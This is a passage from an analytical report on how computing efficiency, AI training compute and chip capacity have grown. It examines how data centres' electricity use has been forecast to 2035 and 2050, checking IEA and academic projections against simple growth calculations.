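0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34

of its former value. If voltage stays the same, the switching energy falls only to 0.7. After three such steps, it would be 4% of the original value with falling voltage and 34% without.

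Voltage stopped falling in step with size because transistors began to leak current. At low voltages, the random motion of electrons can carry current through a transistor that is supposed to be off. In very thin structures, electrons can also pass through barriers by quantum tunnelling. Leakage wastes energy and heats the chip, which then needs more cooling.

Kaarsberg and Shankar report that most experts date the end of Dennard scaling to 2005 or 2006, while Koomey puts it at around 2000. Processor clock speeds levelled off at about 3 gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers began putting more cores, or separate processing units, on each chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and passed 100 billion in 2023. A forecaster who watched only transistor counts would have missed the change in energy efficiency.

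Kaarsberg and Shankar also suggest that the end of Dennard scaling helped start an exponential rise in computing's electricity use that became noticeable by 2010. That timing is wrong for data centres, since their electricity use in the United States nearly stopped growing just after 2010.

### How far efficiency can still improve

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 as

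E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins the result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that never erased information could in principle use less, but conventional chips erase bits constantly.

The 2015 report's figure of 10⁻¹⁴ joules is about 3.5 million times this limit. Later estimates for processors leave much less room.

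| Energy per transition | What it describes | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Years to reach the limit, doubling every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ J | Whole system, 2015 report | 3.5 million | 56 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ J | "Current" level, 2021 slides | 35,000 | 39 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ J | Processor chip, 2020 report | 3,500 | 31 |
| 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | Processor, 2021 slides | 2,100 | 29 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, since a whole system also uses energy for memory and for moving data between chips. But a forecaster who used the first row for processor chips would expect efficiency to keep improving for about 25 years longer than the third row allows.

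In practice, reliable switching takes more energy than the Landauer limit. In a simple model, heat makes a switch flip by accident with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds it in place. At the Landauer limit this probability is one half, so the switch would be useless. Reducing it to one in 10²⁰ takes about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 66 times the limit. A processor making 10¹⁹ transitions a second would still have an error about every ten seconds. Starting from 10⁻¹⁷ joules, efficiency could improve roughly 50-fold before reaching 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which would take about 15 years at Koomey's slower rate.

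The industry's own estimates of what is practical are also well above the Landauer limit. The 2015 report put the practical minimum for a whole system at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a thousandth of its starting figure. In 2021 Zhirnov set a target of 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a hundredth of what his chart gave as the current level. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years for another twenty years, it would rise 207-fold, about twice the gain from meeting that target.

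These limits apply to the energy used per transition, but a chip can also save energy by making fewer transitions for each useful calculation. The 2020 report's goal was to make computing more than a million times as energy-efficient. Starting from 10⁻¹⁷ joules per transition, reaching the Landauer limit would provide only a 3,500-fold gain, so chips would also have to cut the number of transitions per calculation at least 290-fold. The two groups acknowledged that nobody clearly understood why processors needed so many.

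Zhirnov cited the human brain as evidence that computers could manage with fewer. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second on 20 watts, about 5,000 times as many per watt as a processor. This figure relies on a rough comparison between brain activity and computer instructions.

Kaarsberg and Shankar see the best near-term opportunity in the choice of instructions, because the most energy-intensive kind uses about a million times as much energy as the least. AI models, for example, can often compute their answers to users with less precise numbers. Developers can save a lot of energy by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, but they can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four times before reaching a single bit.

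## AI compute since 2018: a fast trend whose rate kept changing

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the number of calculations used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of about 11.5-fold a year, far faster than the 58% a year that the chip industry had assumed for general-purpose computers. Growth slowed at about the time OpenAI published this figure, but it has still been roughly threefold to fivefold a year since.

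### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

To train a model, a developer runs it over large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted fifteen well-known systems, including AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program.

For most systems, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications directly. For the others, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. They gave the results in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

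AlphaGo Zero needed about 300,000 times as many calculations as AlexNet, or eighteen doublings in a little over five years. The researchers aimed for their estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three. Even if the ratio between the two systems were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would be between 3.1 and 3.7 months, so the past rate was fairly certain, at least for the systems they chose.

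Most of the growth came from researchers using more chips at once, though faster chips also contributed. From 2012 to 2014 most researchers used one to eight graphics processors, and over the next two years large projects used 10 to 100. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But if compute grew 11.5-fold a year and hardware did not get cheaper, spending that started at $5 million would reach $1 trillion in five years.

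OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years but warned that past growth could not show how long it would last. Within two months, Carey (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would happen if it continued.

### When one training run would have cost the whole US economy

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked out when the trend would become unaffordable. At Google's rental prices for its AI chips, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million.

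| Cost of the largest training run | Comparison | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | Search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | October 2024 |
| About $26 trillion | US gross domestic product | June 2026 |

The last date is easy to check. US output in mid-2026 would be about 57,000 times $450 million, or just under sixteen doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, growing that much would take about four and a half years, starting from the end of 2021.

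Cheaper computing would delay the date only slightly. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every four years, the cost of the largest run would pass US output in November 2026, five months later than if prices stayed constant. If it bought twice as much every two years, the date would be May 2027. Even at that rate, the cost of the largest run would grow about eightfold a year.

Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, the trend would require a single model to use all of these chips for three years. A supply ten times larger would delay that date by only a year. In the chip industry's 2020 forecast, a tenfold change in the starting level moved the date by eleven years, because computing's energy use grew only 26% a year and the energy supply grew 2%.

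They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. They expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, with more of AI's progress coming from better algorithms. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as physicists had spent finding the Higgs boson.

### The trend had already broken

Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But they noted that training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while their trend line predicted 20,000. A blog post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, drew a stronger conclusion from similar data, counting less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten.

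The two accounts differ mainly in where the line starts. Training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days in 2017. A line that starts there and doubles every 3.4 months reaches about 950,000 petaflop/s-days by the time of GPT-3, nearly 50 times the figure on Lohn and Musser's line. GPT-3 was therefore below the trend by a factor of either five or 260, depending on the line. A factor of five is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart.

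Growth then sped up again, though not to its former rate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Our World in Data, which publishes charts based on Epoch AI's database, puts growth for all notable models at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At these rates, compute doubles every five to six months.

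The highest estimate in that database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 3,000 times as many as GPT-3 used, which works out to growth of about 3.6-fold a year. At Lohn and Musser's prices, those operations, about 11 million petaflop/s-days, would have cost $4.9 billion. That is more than the National Ignition Facility cost, but a model on the trend line from 2018 would have used roughly 10,000 times as many operations by then.

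The latest records suggest that growth may have slowed again. Epoch AI previously listed the training run for Grok 4, a July 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-6 Astra came fourteen months later, and the increase between the two is equivalent to growth of only 1.7-fold a year. But two estimates are weak evidence, and about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

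### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

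His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there replied that "most" still leaves room for a few larger models, perhaps including Anthropic's most capable ones.

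If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' recent training runs, they have overestimated growth. For example, if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were three times too high, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.0-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The disclosure also makes it harder to forecast compute from expected improvements in AI, because a developer can produce a leading model without using a record amount of compute.

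### New chips and the total in use

Companies use AI chips to run models as well as to train them, so electricity planners need to know about all the chips, not only those used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI measures the chips' capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

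*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowing may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

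Quarterly figures for a single supplier can vary much more. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, shipments would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Growth in new capacity differs from growth in total capacity. In the simplified example below, sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each later year, and nobody retires any chips.

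| Year | New capacity | Growth in new capacity | Total capacity | Growth in total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

Growth in the total keeps falling for years after sales settle at their new rate. Published estimates follow a similar pattern. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found 2.6-fold growth in the most recent year. An analyst who extended Emberson's average for five years would forecast four times as much capacity as one who assumed 2.5-fold annual growth.

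Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. How fast agents run depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. Neither growth rate applies directly to electricity use, which depends on how much power the chips draw.

Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the total supply of chips for long. If one run uses 2% of the world's AI capacity, and the compute for such runs grows fivefold a year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, a run of the same length would need every AI chip in the world after six years. Epoch AI concludes that companies would have to build capacity faster to keep training compute growing at its past rate. It notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for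 the world's hardware budget.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. The companies can still borrow or raise money from investors, so the shortfall doesn't show when a slowdown would come.

### From compute to power

To convert a training run into power, an analyst needs to know how efficient the chips are and how long the run takes:

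average power = operations / (operations per joule × length of run in seconds)

The number of operations per joule should cover the whole site, at the precision and utilisation of the run.

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre, with computing capacity equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 GW. Amazon built it for Anthropic. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If the site's chips ran at a third of their maximum speed, it would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 4.2 × 10¹¹ per joule if it drew the full 1.1 GW.

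A run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would then take about 23 days and use 0.6 TWh, about a thousandth of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The same run spread over 100 days on fewer chips would need an average of only 0.26 GW. Using 16-bit numbers at half the speed would double the energy. These figures exclude experiments and failed runs.

Forecasters can also go wrong by counting only the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 GW before any overheads, or roughly 670 watts each. New Carlisle has about 1,570 watts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, because it also powers the rest of the servers, the networking and the cooling, and because its chips differ from the world average. At that rate, the 15 million would need about 24 GW, which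 fits Epoch AI's description of AI as using tens of gigawatts.

The same formula works for growth rates. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold in a year and its chips become 40% more efficient, the power it needs rises 2.9-fold. If its training runs also become 30% longer, power rises only 2.2-fold. But runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. If they started at three months, they would take more than three years after a decade, and their chips would be obsolete before they finished.

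### How long the largest site could keep growing

Physical limits can show the longest a growth rate could last. In September 2026 the computing equipment at the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, drew an estimated 0.95 GW. The world's electricity use averaged about 3,300 GW in 2025, roughly 3,400 times as much.

Three rough estimates of how fast the largest sites' power is growing are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. It put the largest system in March 2025, the original Colossus, at 0.3 GW. Growth from 0.3 GW to 0.95 GW in eighteen months is about 2.2-fold a year, though the two figures may treat cooling differently.

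The third estimate starts from compute. Epoch AI found that the largest computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in power of about 2.45-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in the largest site's power | Years until it equals world electricity use in 2025 | Date |
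|---|---|---|
| 2.45-fold | 9.1 | late 2035 |
| 2.2-fold | 10.3 | early 2037 |
| 2-fold | 11.7 | mid-2038 |
| 1.5-fold | 20.1 | late 2046 |

At 2.2-fold growth, the calculation is

ln(3,300 / 0.95) / ln(2.2) ≈ 10.3 years

The date would be about five months later if world electricity use grew by 3% a year, and about ten months earlier if the true value for Colossus 2 were twice the starting figure.

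No site will use all the world's electricity, so growth must slow before these dates. At 2.2-fold annual growth, the largest site would draw 49 GW in September 2031, nearly as much as all the world's data centres averaged in 2025. Two years later it would draw 237 GW, or 7% of the world's electricity use. Money, grid connections or the supply of chips could stop growth before either point, but the calculation cannot show which will or when.

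Developers' plans imply slightly slower growth. The planned sites listed by Epoch AI would raise the capacity of the largest site from 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every eight months. Companies may delay these projects or announce larger ones. They can also split a training run between several sites, so the largest site could stop growing while AI's total electricity use kept rising.

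### A forecast that let growth slow down

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, projected training compute decades ahead in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She separately projected how much developers would spend on the largest training run and how much computation a dollar would buy, rather than extending the trend in compute. She also treated improvements in algorithms separately.

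In her central projection, spending on the largest run reached $1 billion by 2025. It then doubled every two years until it reached 1% of US output, and after that grew only as fast as the economy. The computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years before eventually levelling off.

These assumptions imply that training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, then about 1.4-fold a year once spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. Between 2025 and 2045, the compute for the largest run would increase about 100,000-fold, compared with 95 trillion-fold if it grew fivefold every year.

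Cotra still had to choose when growth would slow and by how much. Her spending ceiling was less than half of the 2.2% of output that Lohn and Musser gave for the Apollo programme. A government that considered AI a matter of national survival might spend more. But readers could see each assumption and change it. The 1.7-fold yearly growth between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra is close to her rate for these years, though the compute estimates for those two models are too uncertain to confirm it.

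### Forecasters who expected too little

Extending the 2018 trend would have greatly overestimated training compute, but most recent forecasts about AI have been too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

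For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. By September, the best score was 94%.

One possible reason is that people are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential growth as numbers or graphs and asked them to estimate a later value. One series was a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000.

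It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Adding the latest yearly rise of 93 five more times would have given 613, less than 3% of the correct value. Participants made larger errors when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not improve their answers, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

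This bias could affect anyone who judges AI's growth from recent yearly increases, because if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, next year's increase will be 2.5 times this year's. But the experiments tested how well people could continue a series with a constant growth rate. Forecasters also have to judge whether the rate will change, and Todd's results do not show whether their errors came from misjudging this or from continuing the series incorrectly. Test scores are a different case because they cannot rise above 100%.

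The bias doesn't explain most of the failures in forecasting electricity either. Utilities in the early 1970s and Andrae and Edler in 2015 calculated exponential growth correctly but assumed rates that turned out to be too high. Todd's scoring also covers a period of unusually fast growth in AI. The same scoring applied to forecasts of data centres' electricity use between 2007 and 2011 would have shown that the EPA's prediction of another doubling was too high.

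## Forecasts now made for 2035 and 2050

Most current forecasts of data centres' electricity use stop at 2030 or 2035. The few that continue to 2050 usually start from the International Energy Agency's figures, so they differ mainly in what happens to growth after 2030.

### The IEA's three paths to 2035

In the base case of its 2025 report, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The agency also modelled a lower case, Headwinds, and a higher one, Lift-Off, which differ in how quickly people take up AI and how soon supply bottlenecks ease.

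| Case | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh | TWh added per year, 2024–2030 | TWh added per year, 2030–2035 | Growth per year, 2024–2030 | Growth per year, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 670 | 700 | 42 | 6 | 8.3% | 1% |
| Base | 945 | 1,200 | 88 | 51 | 14.7% | 5% |
| Lift-Off | 1,260 | 1,700 | 141 | 88 | 20.4% | 6% |

In all three cases, data centres' electricity use rises by less each year after 2030 than before. A straight line through the base case's figures for 2024 and 2030 would reach about 1,390 TWh in 2035, 16% above the IEA's figure, and steady growth of 14.7% a year would reach 1,880 TWh. The IEA's figure is closer to that of a log t curve through its figures for 2025 and 2030, which reaches about 1,110 TWh.

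Readers can easily mistake the base case for a maximum. Khattak, a trade journalist, wrote that consumption could climb "as high as 1,200 TWh by 2035 in the base case", but consumption is about 40% higher in the Lift-Off case.

One year of new data has not shown which case is most accurate. If each case had grown at a constant percentage from 2024, consumption in 2025 would have been about 450 TWh in Headwinds, 476 in the base case and 500 in Lift-Off. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, between the base case and Lift-Off, but those two differ by less than the uncertainty in most estimates of a past year.

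In April 2026 the IEA kept its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged, at 950 TWh. It expected AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. Their consumption grew 50% in 2025, so the projection assumes that the growth rate will halve.

The 2030 total depends heavily on that slowdown, as a rough calculation shows. If AI-focused sites used a quarter of data centres' electricity in 2025, or about 121 TWh, tripling would bring their use to 364 TWh in 2030. Other data centres' use would then have to grow 10% a year for the total to reach 950 TWh. If AI-focused sites' use instead kept growing 50% a year, it alone would reach about 920 TWh in 2030, and the total would be about 1,500 TWh, well above Lift-Off.

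The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the bottlenecks that make such growth unlikely before 2030. Developers need gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, and chip makers are short of memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit. But companies are spending heavily to remove these bottlenecks, and the IEA says this spending, along with rapid uptake of energy-intensive uses of AI, could push consumption after 2030 above its current projection. The slowdown after 2030 is therefore the least certain part of the IEA's forecast and the most important part for anyone extending it to 2050.

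The IEA expects the world's electricity consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. At 950 TWh, data centres would use only about 3% of the 2030 total and account for about 9% of the increase.

### The November 2026 World Energy Outlook

The IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026, during an energy crisis caused by conflict around the Strait of Hormuz. Evans (2026) reported in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year. This is weak evidence that the forecasts for data centres also changed little, because data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity and a large revision to their consumption would barely alter the totals.

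For its outlook, the IEA used satellite images to follow 93 very large AI data centres and found that their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Fewer than 100 such projects would together need 50 GW, about the United Kingdom's peak demand.

Tenfold growth in two years is about 3.2-fold a year, while consumption by all data centres grew by 17% in 2025. The satellite figure covers a group of sites that barely existed two years earlier, so they grew from a very low base. If all data centres grew at that rate, their annual consumption would exceed the whole world's 2025 electricity use in under four years.

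The 50 GW figure is more useful for checking the forecast. If all the projects ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly all of the 465 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to add to their annual use between 2025 and 2030. At 60% of full power they would use 263 TWh, a little over half of it. The projects are large enough to account for much of the forecast growth if developers finish them by 2030.

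### Two historical regimes extended to 2050

*Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, June 2026) contains one of the few detailed forecasts for 2050. The pathways are five storylines about population, income and politics that climate researchers use to make their scenarios comparable. On the middle pathway, data centres use about 2,500 TWh in 2050, with a range of 770 to 4,300 TWh. The central figure is about 5% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year.

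Fan and colleagues took the IEA's figures up to 2030 and then used two historical periods to set the range. From 2010 to 2017, efficiency gains roughly offset the growing demand for computing. From 2020 to 2024, demand grew faster than efficiency. For each period they estimated how data centres' electricity use had changed along with a United Nations index of digital government, which combines telecoms infrastructure, education and online public services. Their equation for each region is

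change in ln(electricity use) = β × change in ln(digital index) + regional term

where β is an elasticity, the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1% change in the index. The regional term covers local influences such as electricity prices and policy, and stays constant in the projections.

They found an average elasticity of −0.5 for the first period and 7.5 for the second. If a region's digitalisation index rises 5% over five years, the first value implies a 2% fall in its data centres' electricity use and the second a 44% rise, before adding the regional term.

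An elasticity of 7.5 is hard to interpret as cause and effect. The AI boom raised electricity use in the early 2020s while the index rose slowly, so in the equation the boom's effect appears as the effect of a small improvement in digital government. Fan and colleagues had data for only six regions, and they present their method as a heuristic for building scenarios rather than as a statistical test.

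The index also slows the projected growth, because its maximum is 1. A region that starts at 0.9 can raise its index by at most 11%. Even with an elasticity of 7.5, that would multiply electricity use by only 2.2, apart from the regional term. This may help explain why the upper end of the range grows more slowly than consumption did in the period on which the forecast is based. Data centres' consumption grew about 11% a year from 2020 to 2024, but a rise from 945 TWh in 2030 to 4,300 TWh in 2050 would require growth of less than 8% a year.

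Fan and colleagues placed their central path between the two regimes by using the IEA's cases for 2035, in which the base case of 1,200 TWh is about halfway between 700 and 1,700 TWh. Their central figure for 2050 therefore depends on the IEA's view of how much growth will slow after 2030. The table below compares that figure with simple extensions of the IEA's figures, all starting from 945 TWh in 2030.

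| What stays constant from 2030 to 2050 | Use in 2050, TWh |
|---|---|
| Yearly addition in the IEA's base case for 2030–2035 (51 TWh) | 1,970 |
| Percentage growth in the IEA's base case for 2030–2035 (4.9%) | 2,460 |
| Yearly addition in the IEA's base case for 2024–2030 (88 TWh) | 2,710 |
| Percentage growth from 2020 to 2024 (11.3%) | 8,100 |
| Percentage growth in the IEA's base case for 2024–2030 (14.7%) | 14,700 |

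The central figure of 2,500 TWh for 2050 is 8% below a straight-line extension of growth from 2024 to 2030. It is also within 2% of what constant percentage growth would give at the slower rate the IEA expects for 2030–2035. A slow exponential and a fairly steep straight line therefore reach nearly the same total in 2050, although they would diverge later. From 2030 onwards the forecast adds an average of 78 TWh a year, less than the IEA expects for the late 2020s, so ninefold growth in data centres' electricity use between 2020 and 2050 is less explosive than it may sound.

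The study's summary gives a range of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh across the five pathways. It omits the lower end of the middle pathway, 770 TWh, which is less than the IEA's central projection for 2030. The summary therefore doesn't show that a second plateau is among the study's possible outcomes.

In North America and Europe, the choice between the two regimes affects the result more than the choice of pathway. In Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, income growth and other social changes matter more. Climate models usually count data centres as part of commercial buildings, and estimate those buildings' energy use from population and economic output. One such model forecasts that all of North America's commercial buildings will use 987 TWh in 2050. Fan and colleagues expect the region's data centres alone to use around 1,200 TWh, so at least one of the two forecasts must be badly wrong.

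### Other forecasts that events have tested or could test

Fan and colleagues also summarise a forecast from an international programme on energy-efficient equipment. It put data centres' consumption at 230 TWh in 2023 and at 250 to 370 TWh in 2030 if governments everywhere adopted efficiency policies. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is already 31% above the top of that range. Part of the gap comes from different starting levels, since the IEA put consumption in 2023 at about 360 TWh.

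Another forecast, by Wijnhoven and Paccou, covers AI alone. It starts from 100 TWh in 2025, and its four scenarios range from 510 to 880 TWh in 2030 and from 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035. The scenario that ends at 190 TWh must therefore fall by at least 63% between 2030 and 2035, a kind of collapse that few other forecasts allow for.

In a high scenario from the oil company Shell, AI-related infrastructure uses around 5,000 TWh in 2050. That is twice Fan and colleagues' central figure, but Shell's figure includes more than data centres.

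### A constant rate that has AI matching all other electricity use

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assumed that AI's electricity use would keep growing at a constant rate. They wrote that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its consumption was growing at a log rate of 0.15 a year. They projected that it would match all other uses combined by about 2050.

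Readers can check the date using the paper's own rates. If AI has a share s of all electricity in 2024, AI's use grows at log rate a and all other use grows at log rate b, the two are equal after

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / (a − b)

years. With s = 0.015 the numerator is 4.18. In their simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith used 0.15 for AI and 0.02 for everything else, so the time is 4.18 / 0.13, or about 32 years. AI would match other uses in 2056.

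| AI's log growth rate | Log growth rate of other uses | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 2052 |
| 0.15 | 0.02, as in the simulation | 2056 |
| 0.15 | 0.0289, recent growth in world electricity use | 2059 |
| 0.127, the average since 2015 | 0.0289 | 2067 |

Even if all other electricity use had stopped growing in 2024, parity would not come until about 2052. But the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that total consumption will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If other uses kept growing that fast, parity would come after 2060.

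Nachtrieb and Smith also mislabel their starting level of 1.5%, which is the IEA's share for all data centres, including those that store files, stream video or run company accounts. According to Fan and colleagues, available US data suggest that AI accounts for less than a quarter of data centres' energy use. Starting from a quarter of 1.5% and keeping the simulation's other rates would delay parity to about 2067.

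But a forecaster who corrects only the starting level would be applying the growth rate of all data centres to AI's consumption alone. At the 50% growth of AI-focused data centres in 2025 (a log growth rate of 0.405), AI's consumption would match all other electricity use in about 2038, even from the smaller starting level. The mislabelling makes the starting level too high and the growth rate too low, and correcting both gives an earlier date. A growth rate from a single boom year is a poor basis for such a calculation, but so is any constant rate extended for decades.

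Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of how soon growth would reach physical limits also depends on the starting level. They found that if energy use grew 15% a year, its waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They started from 633 exajoules, the world's total energy use, so they were assuming that cars, heating and steelmaking all grow as fast as data centres. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, and starting from that figure would delay the date by 40 years.

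Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth long before then. The 40-year delay does not affect their main point, that any constant growth rate eventually reaches limits, but it does make the paper a poor source for a 2050 forecast. At the paper's growth rates, data centres would use about 20,500 TWh in 2050, which is eight times Fan and colleagues' central figure but still well short of parity.

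### An economic model with fixed efficiency

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, linked AI's growth to the economy by adding an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which finds the prices at which energy supply and demand balance. In their baseline, AI's electricity use in the United States grows about 3.5% a year, from about 420 TWh in 2030 to 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity.

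The model's starting level again seems to cover more than AI. Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 46% of the IEA's world total. The same share of a 950 TWh world total in 2030 would be about 440 TWh, so the model's AI sector uses almost as much electricity as all US data centres are likely to use that year.

The baseline holds the energy per calculation constant, as the chip industry's 2015 forecast did, so computation and electricity use grow at the same rate. Its total is moderate because the amount of computation only doubles between 2030 and 2050. By comparison, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently been doubling about every nine months.

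In Kim and colleagues' Rapid scenario, efficiency improves by 34% a year until 2035, doubling every 2.34 years. That rate is historically ordinary and in the middle of the 30–40% that the IEA reports for leading AI chips. Yet Kim and colleagues found that it pushed electricity use to "implausibly low levels", and they treated the scenario as a stress test. The result is probably implausible because the scenario combines a realistic rate of efficiency improvement with very slow growth in computation.

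In the Slow scenario, efficiency rises by 180% per decade, about 11% a year, and electricity use falls by less. Kim and colleagues also found that the date when demand starts to outgrow efficiency can shift by decades if efficiency gains are slower but continue, rather than rapid but soon level off.

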